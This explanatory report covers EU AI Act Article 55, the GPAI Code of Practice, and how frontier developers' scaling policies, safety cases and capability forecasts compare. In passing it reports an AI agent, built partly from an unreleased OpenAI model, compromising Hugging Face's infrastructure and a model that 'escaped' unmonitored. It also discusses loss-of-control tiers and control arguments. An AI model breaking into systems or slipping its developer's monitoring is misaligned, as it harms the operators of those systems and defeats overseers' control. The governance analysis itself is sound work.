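# Safety cases, scaling policies and capability forecasts as documents that frontier AI providers owe regulators

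## What are these three documents, and which laws require them?

Scaling policies, safety cases and capability forecasts are documents in which a developer of advanced AI explains how it deals with the risk that its models could cause large-scale harm. A scaling policy covers the whole company and specifies which model capabilities require stronger safeguards or a halt. In a safety case, the developer argues from evidence, such as test results, that one system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In a capability forecast, the developer estimates when its models will reach a more dangerous level of capability and gives its reasons and its uncertainty.

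Suppose a company's best model can help an amateur repeat a known cyberattack but cannot find new flaws in well-defended systems on its own. The company's scaling policy would set the second ability as a threshold and list the protections that must be ready before any model crosses it. To release its next model, the company would present test results in a safety case and argue either that the model falls short of the threshold or that the protections work. In its forecast, the company might estimate that a model will cross the threshold in six to twelve months and explain why. A regulator would need the safety case to judge whether this model meets the policy's rules, and the forecast for warning about the next one.

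The European Union's AI Act, the main EU law on the subject, imposes duties on companies but doesn't mention any of the three documents. The Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary text from July 2025, the Code of Practice ("the Code"), specifies documents for meeting those duties. The Code's version of a scaling policy is the Safety and Security Framework ("the Framework"). Most of what belongs in a safety case goes into the Safety and Security Model Report ("the Model Report"). Forecasts have no document of their own and are included in the other two.

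### Which models and companies the EU rules cover

Article 55 of the Act places the relevant duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers gives a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under the Act, systemic risks are risks specific to the most capable models that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products other companies build on those models.

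The European Commission's *Article 51* page, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, gives two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The second is for the Commission, the EU's executive, to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that reaches frontier performance with little compute can therefore still come under Article 55.

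Providers can contest the presumption. According to the European Commission, a provider must notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and can argue in the same notice that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The duties apply from the time the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it notifies the provider. If it rejects the argument, they continue, and a provider that put off its risk assessment while it waited is already late.

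It is doubtful that 10^25 is still the right threshold. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter attached a statement to it, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that hosts copies of the Act and the Code, reproduces on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates of hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore criteria other than compute.

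The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note viewed by the news service MLex, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. The consolidated text of July still set the threshold at 10^25. The drafters designed the documents for a handful of companies at the frontier. If training runs keep growing and the threshold doesn't change, companies well behind the frontier will have to produce them too.

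A provider is a company, wherever it is based, that develops a model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The Commission interprets placing on the market to include offering the model through downloads or cloud services, or integrating it into an app. The Commission also includes use of the model in a company's internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A company therefore cannot count on avoiding Article 55 just by keeping its strongest model in-house.

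Most companies that adapt someone else's model are not covered, because they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The Act's exemptions for free and open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines behind these readings are not binding, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

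### The four duties of Article 55

The first paragraph of the article, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page gives in full, is short. A provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
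- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information about them and about possible corrective measures, without undue delay, to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
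- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Only points (a) and (c) mention anything in writing. Point (a) requires a record of adversarial tests, and point (c) requires reports on serious incidents, meaning events that cause one of the grave harms listed in the Act. Point (b), the duty closest to all three documents, does not mention a policy, a justification or an estimate of future capabilities. The Act therefore requires a provider to manage its risks but does not specify what it must hand over as proof.

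The article's second paragraph fills part of that gap by setting out how a provider can demonstrate compliance. A provider may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard is legally presumed to conform to the Act, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

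### The legal weight of the Code

The Code therefore carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes itself as a guiding document for demonstrating compliance and adds that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for this purpose. A signatory with a complete Framework and a complete Model Report can thus give the AI Office a good answer on how it meets Article 55, but the AI Office can still find that answer insufficient.

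In return, a signatory mostly gets a simpler relationship with its supervisor. In its *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and says they benefit from increased trust. Signatories also discuss how to apply the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. If the text changes, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a signature on the old version does not carry over automatically.

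"EU law requires a Model Report" is therefore shorthand. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk and to be able to show that they have. The Code specifies a Model Report as the way to show this, and a company commits to that by signing the Code. A company that has not signed must still meet the Act's requirements, but it has not committed to using a Model Report.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

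At the start of August 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. The count is a poor guide to how many companies owe the AI Office a Framework, because any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the Code, and companies that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model may choose to sign its Safety and Security chapter.

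xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a special case: it signed the Safety and Security chapter and nothing else. It announced the decision on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), two days before the duties began to apply. For transparency and copyright it must demonstrate compliance by other means. For the documents discussed here it stands where Google and OpenAI stand.

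Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories a year later. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta accepted a different EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, which has no bearing on Article 55. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either, though their absence is weaker evidence of refusal than Meta's public announcement.

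The texts partly support Kaplan's complaint. Article 55 doesn't mention estimates of when future models will arrive or a report to the AI Office before each release, while the Code includes both. One could reply that point (b) covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that a company can hardly assess the risks of what it is developing without some idea of how capable the result will be. This seems a fairly strong argument for forecasts in general, but a weaker one for the Code's finer details, such as the number of sample outputs a provider must attach from each evaluation, which are one of several reasonable ways to meet the duty.

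A company that refuses the Code is still bound by the duties. According to the European Commission, it must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluation, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

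The gap analysis gives the Code influence over companies that never signed it. For example, a non-signatory with a company-wide risk policy but no timeline estimates would have to list the missing estimates as a gap and argue that something else serves the same purpose. That argument may succeed, but the company has to justify its approach against each of the Code's measures, whereas a signatory only has to cite the relevant page of its Framework.

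### Where each document sits in EU law

The Code consists of ten commitments, which it divides into numbered measures. Two of the commitments carry nearly everything of interest here.

| Document | What a regulator can learn from it | Counterpart in the Code | Core of the Code's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy | How the company manages risk across all its models | The Framework: Commitment 1 | Processes and measures that keep systemic risks acceptable |
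| Safety case | Why the company considers this model acceptable | The Model Report: Commitment 7, above all Measure 7.2 | A detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Capability forecast | What more dangerous capabilities are coming, and when | No separate document: Measure 1.1(2)(c) in the Framework and Measure 7.3(4) in the Model Report | Estimated timelines for crossing the next risk tier; a description of the next six months of development |

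The first row is the closest match. A Framework, like a scaling policy, sets capability levels in advance and describes the safeguards the company would need at each. The Code calls these levels *systemic risk tiers*. They must be measurable, and the company must define at least one that its model has not yet reached. The Model Report and the forecasts both depend on these tiers, because the company uses them to justify a release and estimates when it will pass the highest tier reached so far.

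One part of the Model Report resembles a safety case. Measure 7.2 requires the justification itself, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and an account of how the provider decided to go ahead. Much of the rest of the report is description and evidence of how the provider built and tested the model and what protections it added. The Code never uses the term "safety case", and a provider could satisfy the wording with a document that specialists in safety cases would not recognise as one.

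The forecast fits least neatly, because the Code splits it between the Framework and the Model Report. In the Framework, a signatory must estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must support it with its assumptions and uncertainties. In the Model Report, the signatory describes in general terms the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, how future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it plans. A regulator must read both for a full picture of what a company expects.

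### State laws in the United States

Of the three documents, only the scaling policy has made it into American state law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's Code with laws in California and New York and concludes that governments are converging on such policies. The paper argues that China should adopt them, since Chinese rules require pre-release assessments and incident reports but no policy of this kind, and the claim of convergence helps support that argument. The two state laws are clearly similar, though.

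California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework must cover how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take when a model passes a threshold. These capabilities include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control. They correspond to three of the four risks that every signatory of the EU chapter must examine. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour.

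New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and likewise requires large developers to publish and implement a framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). Both statutes make the policy a legal duty, whereas the EU Code's Framework binds only companies that sign the Code. They also require developers to publish the policy, while the Code's signatories give the AI Office the unredacted text and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

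The deadlines for reporting incidents are hard to rank because they apply to different kinds of events. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, even if nobody has been hurt yet. New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The Code's limits start when a provider learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. The shortest is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and providers have up to ten days to report a death.

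## What does a scaling policy contain?

In a scaling policy, a developer promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain protections in place or stop. To write one, the developer names a risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and works out which ability a model would need to make that risk much worse. It turns this ability into a threshold that a test can detect, and decides when to run the test. Before it knows any results, it commits to the safeguard or halt that will follow if a model crosses the threshold.

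The early commitment is important because a company with a finished model has already spent the money and so has a strong incentive to judge the risk tolerable. The threshold is based on capabilities because a developer can test what a model is able to do, but nobody can directly measure how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, calls capability levels a proxy for risk, meaning that past a certain level the company presumes the risk is intolerable unless it adds protection.

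Not every published policy works this way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea in 2023, compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards against misuse of a released model, but only nine contain the capability thresholds on which the method depends, and only eight contain conditions for halting development.

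### What Measure 1.1 requires of a Framework

The Code adopts the same method and specifies what the document must contain. The text by Samwald and colleagues requires a Framework to be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A signatory therefore cannot satisfy Measure 1.1 just by copying what most of its competitors do. The Framework must outline how the signatory assesses and reduces systemic risk, and then cover a list of specific points.

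The list begins with trigger points, which determine when a signatory runs lighter tests on a model. These tests can be automated and must continue throughout the model's life, in addition to the full risk assessment required before release. The signatory sets out and justifies its trigger points in the Framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any company may copy, puts a trigger at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after each later phase of training. It adds triggers before the company gives the model new tools, opens it to new teams or uses it to run significant internal operations. The template leaves the justification for the company to fill in.

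Testing triggers inside the company matter because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026 an AI agent compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI traced the intrusion to a combination of its own models, one of them unreleased, all running with reduced refusals of cyber requests. A policy that requires testing only just before release would not have covered that unreleased model.

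The Framework then sets out the criteria the signatory uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, including the systemic risk tiers, and describes the mitigations it would need at each tier. This description only has to be high-level, so the AI Office might learn that a company would restrict cyber features to vetted customers at a certain tier, but not how the vetting works. This part of the Framework also includes the timeline estimates for higher tiers.

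The Framework must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and if so, by what process. This requirement is weak because a signatory can comply by stating that no outsider has any influence. Independent evaluations of the model do not count as such influence, because the Code deals with them elsewhere.

The last two items are how the company allocates responsibility internally and how it updates the Framework. An update takes effect as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's governance rules require. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The signatory must also review the whole Framework at least once a year after release.

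### Risk tiers, the safety margin and the rule on proceeding

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including one that the model has not reached. It may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk itself. A signatory must use tiers for the four risks that every signatory has to examine. For any other systemic risk it identifies, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

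The requirement to define a tier that the signatory's models have not yet reached addresses a complaint about older policies. Pistillo notes that Anthropic's October 2024 policy left its highest thresholds undefined while the company was still working on them. A company in that position has no rule for its next model. Under the Code, a signatory whose model passes its top tier has to define a higher tier.

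Reaching a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. In practice, acceptability usually depends on whether the protections match the tier. The signatory has to describe how it uses the tiers to make a decision, and justify why using them this way keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

The signatory must also leave a safety margin. According to Samwald and colleagues, the margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for example when someone connects it to better tools. It also has to allow for errors in the assessment, since testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do and similar assessments have been inaccurate before. Users may also get around the mitigations or switch them off, and the margin has to cover that too.

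The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and companies have found this hard to work out. The first version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to leave room for growth before a model reached a threshold, according to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

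Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or will foreseeably soon stop being acceptable, it must correct this before proceeding. That can mean holding the model back, restricting access or withdrawing a model already on the market. The signatory then adds mitigations and repeats the risk identification, the analysis and the decision on whether to proceed.

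### One cyber-offence tier, from definition to decision

The second of the two cyber tiers in METR's template covers models that could run sophisticated attack campaigns over several days without human help. Nobody could test for that ability directly, so the template adds a measurable threshold. A model reaches the tier when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert 40 hours. The first tier uses the same test with eight-hour challenges.

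Each tier comes with protections and deadlines. For tier 1, before development begins, the company needs security that stops most attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Before release, it needs identity checks on users of advanced cyber features, monitoring for criminal use, and filters. For tier 2, the security in place before development begins must withstand sophisticated state-level attackers. Only highly vetted teams may then use the model without its safety restrictions, and only in isolated test environments. A release requires background checks on users, limits on how much they can do, and direct contact with national cyber authorities.

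Suppose a company's best model solves 12-hour challenges half the time. The model has reached tier 1, and tier 2 is the unreached tier that the Code requires. The company trains a successor, expects it to manage about 25 hours, and keeps its tier 1 security. The lighter tests during training show no cause for concern. The full evaluation before release puts the new model at 30 hours, which looks well below 40.

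The safety margin can reverse that result. Suppose outside testers with better tools got a figure from the previous model that was 1.4 times the company's own. If the company applies the same correction, the new model scores 30 × 1.4 = 42 hours, and the company has a tier 2 model with tier 1 protections. Measure 4.2 then requires it to hold back or restrict the release, upgrade its protections and assess the model again. With a correction of 1.3, the figure would be 39 hours and the company could argue for a release under tier 1 rules, though it would have to explain why a model one hour below the threshold will not soon cross it. The company makes the tests and picks the correction, so it has a good deal of control over which tier the model falls into.

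Timing is also a problem. The template requires tier 2 security at the start of development, but this company learned only after training that its model was tier 2. By then the weights had spent months on servers that a capable state could break into. A safeguard with such an early deadline works only if the company correctly predicts, before training, which tier the model will reach.

METR warns that its sample mitigations may not be sufficient and that the tiers do not cover every scenario. Both cyber tiers are based on what a model can do on its own. A model that made mediocre human hackers much more dangerous could stay below the eight-hour threshold and still greatly increase the risk, so a serious Framework would probably also need a tier for models that assist human hackers.

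### Who is responsible inside the company

A halt also depends on who has the authority to order one. Commitment 8 of the Code divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Risk *owners* manage the risk and deal with serious incidents, others support and monitor that work, a supervisory body oversees it, and someone independently checks that the processes are adequate (*assurance*).

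Samwald and colleagues describe an arrangement that is presumed to be good enough under the Code, though a signatory can choose its own. A board committee or independent council is responsible for oversight. Senior managers who run research or products own the risks that their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles monitoring and must not also be responsible for research or products, so that the executive who wants to launch a model isn't also the one who checks whether it is safe. An internal audit function supports whoever provides assurance.

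Measure 8.2 adds that these people need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture. Its signs of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models and oversees the policy's implementation, so one person does work that the Code's model arrangement would divide. Anthropic partly offsets this by sharing the decisions with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. About once a year, it also commissions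 an outside review of whether it followed its procedures.

In late 2026 it was still unclear how much separation of responsibilities the Code requires, so the European Commission published a legal study on the question. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, concentrates on the division of responsibilities in Measure 8.1 "because the need for clarification is greatest here". It interprets the measure from its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a detailed checklist. Signatories got this guidance almost three months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

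### How the companies' own policies compare

Companies may send the AI Office different documents from their best-known policies. Anthropic says that its policy is not designed to cover every legal obligation and that it deals with the rest in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 that explains how its practices fit the Code and Californian law. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. A gap between a public policy and the Code therefore doesn't prove a breach, but it shows where the Code requires more than the company has chosen to promise.

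Of the three policies below, only Google DeepMind's (version 3.0, which METR examined in December 2025) covers all four risks for which the Code requires tiers.

| Risk that needs tiers under the Code | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Chemical and biological only, with separate thresholds for novel and non-novel weapons | Chemical and biological only | All four |
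| Cyber offence | No threshold | Covered | Covered |
| Loss of control | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | AI self-improvement | Misalignment; automated machine-learning research |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Not covered | Covered |

Anthropic's table of thresholds has a surprising gap for cyber offence, since METR listed cyber operations among the threats that version 2.2 covered. OpenAI deliberately dropped persuasion, which was a risk category in its first Preparedness Framework but is not among the three in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the removal in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the old Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act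 on a belief that went against their own interest. He argued that a need for wider social responses did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the risk.

A signatory doesn't have this choice under the Code, but defining the tier is difficult. The August 2025 version of METR's template lists safeguards against manipulation but leaves the definition of the tier blank.

Measurability is a problem for other risks too, especially at the highest levels. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give details of the evaluations that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research shows why. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if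 models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure of scale, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year. A company can calculate that figure, but deciding how much of the speed-up came from AI requires judgement.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold in its policy at the time. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as if it were unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. That seems a sensible way to handle a test that no longer gives clear results, and a Framework could make it a rule.

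### Halts and competitors

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

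Anthropic defends the change with a collective-action argument. If a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this has not yet happened. It still commits to delay in one scenario, when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that the company remains free to pause, but every company has that freedom, and the statement creates no commitment that anyone could enforce.

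*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, replies that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and earlier versions said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This defence fits the record, but it also supports the critics, because a promise that a company may withdraw when its rivals make it hard to keep offers the least assurance under strong competition.

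According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase.

Measure 4.2 of the Code makes no exception for what competitors do, so on paper Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when they signed it. A signatory could still try to account for competitors in its acceptance criteria. The Code requires that the risks "stemming from the model" be acceptable, and a company might argue that this phrase covers only the risks the model adds to what rival models already make possible. On that reading, one reckless release would lower the standard for everyone. The AI Office has good reason to reject that reading, since the Code's purpose is to keep systemic risk acceptable, but the wording doesn't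 clearly rule it out.

The Code's rule also covers development, which some companies' policies leave out. METR found no conditions for halting development in the policies of Amazon and xAI, both of which have signed the safety chapter.

Providers do sometimes halt development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for those at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Much of the research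 on Astra also had to wait until it met a tougher security standard.

This is the best evidence so far that a threshold can delay valuable work. It is hard to tell how much the policy contributed, because the break-in at Hugging Face had just given OpenAI another strong reason to stop. The events also exposed a gap in the company's safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. The company made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more compute, and announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

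### Who decides what is acceptable

Companies choose their own thresholds, which can be hard for outsiders to compare. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical threats, as METR quotes it, covers a model that gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science education, meaningful help with a known threat, and Critical if it does much the same for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's novice could fit either description, so the same model could be rated High by OpenAI and Critical by Microsoft.

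Pistillo collects other researchers' complaints that the thresholds in scaling policies are too loose, that they cover too few risks, and that outsiders can't verify them. Under the second draft of the Code, signatories were to define their tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale", which partly addressed the last complaint. The final Measure 4.1 does not contain that requirement, so an AI Office official who compares two Frameworks may first have to work out whether their tiers mean the same thing.

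One reply is that companies know their own models best and that an official threshold could be out of date within months. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since its policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Not all the changes weakened the policy. Version 3.2, for instance, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments.

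Other revisions show why critics worry that companies will loosen their policies. Anthropic once completed its evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company's explanation, that rushing makes the tests worse, is plausible. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. The Code requires a signatory's security goal to include insider threats. A company could still loosen other parts of its Framework under the Code, but it would have to give the AI Office its reasons in a changelog.

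"Acceptable" risk is harder to define than any threshold. The Code sets no maximum probability of harm or number of deaths. Each signatory writes its own criteria, applies them to its own test results and justifies the outcome. Anthropic's policy is even further from a fixed limit, because the company asks whether its models' benefits justify their risks. A company that expects its technology to transform the economy for the better can justify a lot of risk that way.

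The argument for this arrangement is that no regulator yet knows enough to set the numbers, and a written justification at least gives the regulator something to challenge. But Anthropic, which writes one of these policies, says the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. That makes it difficult to defend self-assessment as more than a temporary solution.

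### A proposal for shared thresholds

Pistillo, of the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes "Frontier Safety Policies Plus", which would replace each company's own capability thresholds with a standard list of *precursory capabilities*. These are simpler skills that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. For example, a model must be able to write working code before it can break into a well-defended network by itself. The list would order these skills from basic ones to those just short of the dangerous ability, and each company would state which skills trigger which protections.

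The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could agree on a first version. Standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), or CEN and CENELEC in Europe, would then turn it into a formal standard. Every company would test for the same things. Warnings would also come earlier, because a model acquires the simpler skills first.

Pistillo considers the objection that this is not feasible because researchers understand capabilities poorly, they may never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, and models would advance during the roughly three years it takes to develop an ISO standard. He proposes starting with the parts on which experts already agree and going first to faster standards bodies, citing a server energy-efficiency standard that began in a smaller consortium.

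A model that lacks a skill necessary for a dangerous ability is safe in that respect, and a test can show this quite convincingly. But a model that has the skill may still be harmless, since customers pay for many of these precursor skills, such as writing code or planning ahead. Nearly every new model would cross the thresholds low on the list, so companies would soon treat them as a formality. The standard would be most useful near the top of the list, where the experts are least likely to agree.

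The second part of the proposal covers what happens after the test. Existing policies already depend on an unstated argument that a model is safe because it cannot do what the thresholds describe. Pistillo wants companies to write out this argument as a safety case at set milestones, such as before further development, internal use and release, and to go no further with a model if the argument fails.

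## What does a safety case contain, and does the EU require one?

A developer that keeps to its scaling policy can show that a new model is below every threshold in the policy, but this doesn't show that a model below those thresholds is safe. A safety case must show both. As Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the developer must justify the policy itself, including its choice of thresholds.

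The EU doesn't require a safety case by that name, but Measure 7.2 of the Code commits signatories to much of its substance.

### Origins in nuclear power, defence and aviation

Safety cases come from industries in which a single accident can kill many people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for AI, dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally checked whether a design followed specific rules, but a plant could comply with every rule and still fail in a way that none of them covered. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these checks didn't push companies to examine the safety of the whole system.

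A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the company, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the company argues convincingly that it is safe. According to Buhl and colleagues, nuclear, petrochemical and rail regulators use safety cases this way and must approve one before they license a company to build or operate a facility. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires, and its Military Aviation Authority has published a manual on safety cases for aircraft. Developers of self-driving cars have since adopted the method.

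Outsiders can read rules, regulators can apply them consistently, and companies usually find it cheaper to show that they have followed them. Buhl and colleagues still prefer safety cases for frontier AI. They argue that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, that developers understand their models better than any regulator does, and that only a handful of wealthy companies would bear the cost. That last reason will weaken if many smaller companies cross the Act's compute threshold.

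### Scope, objectives, arguments and evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The *scope* specifies the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In their example, the developer offers a model online to anyone with a free account. The argument allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for limited further training. If the model improves more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

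The *objective* defines what "safe enough" means. In the same example, the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. A developer relying only on the accident record would need about 30 million accident-free years to be 95% confident of meeting that limit, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier AI. Their objective is only that the risk is not unacceptable. They admit this leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but think a number would suggest more rigour than the methods can provide.

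The *arguments* explain why the evidence is enough to meet the objective. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause serious harm (inability), that the developer's safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it (control), or that the model reliably behaves well even though it could cause such harm (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have checked the model (deference).

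The *evidence* can include test results, mathematical models, expert judgement and records of how the company works. A safety case differs from a file of such evidence in that it explains why each item matters. A developer might submit 40 excellent test reports without explaining why those tests cover the ways its model could do harm.

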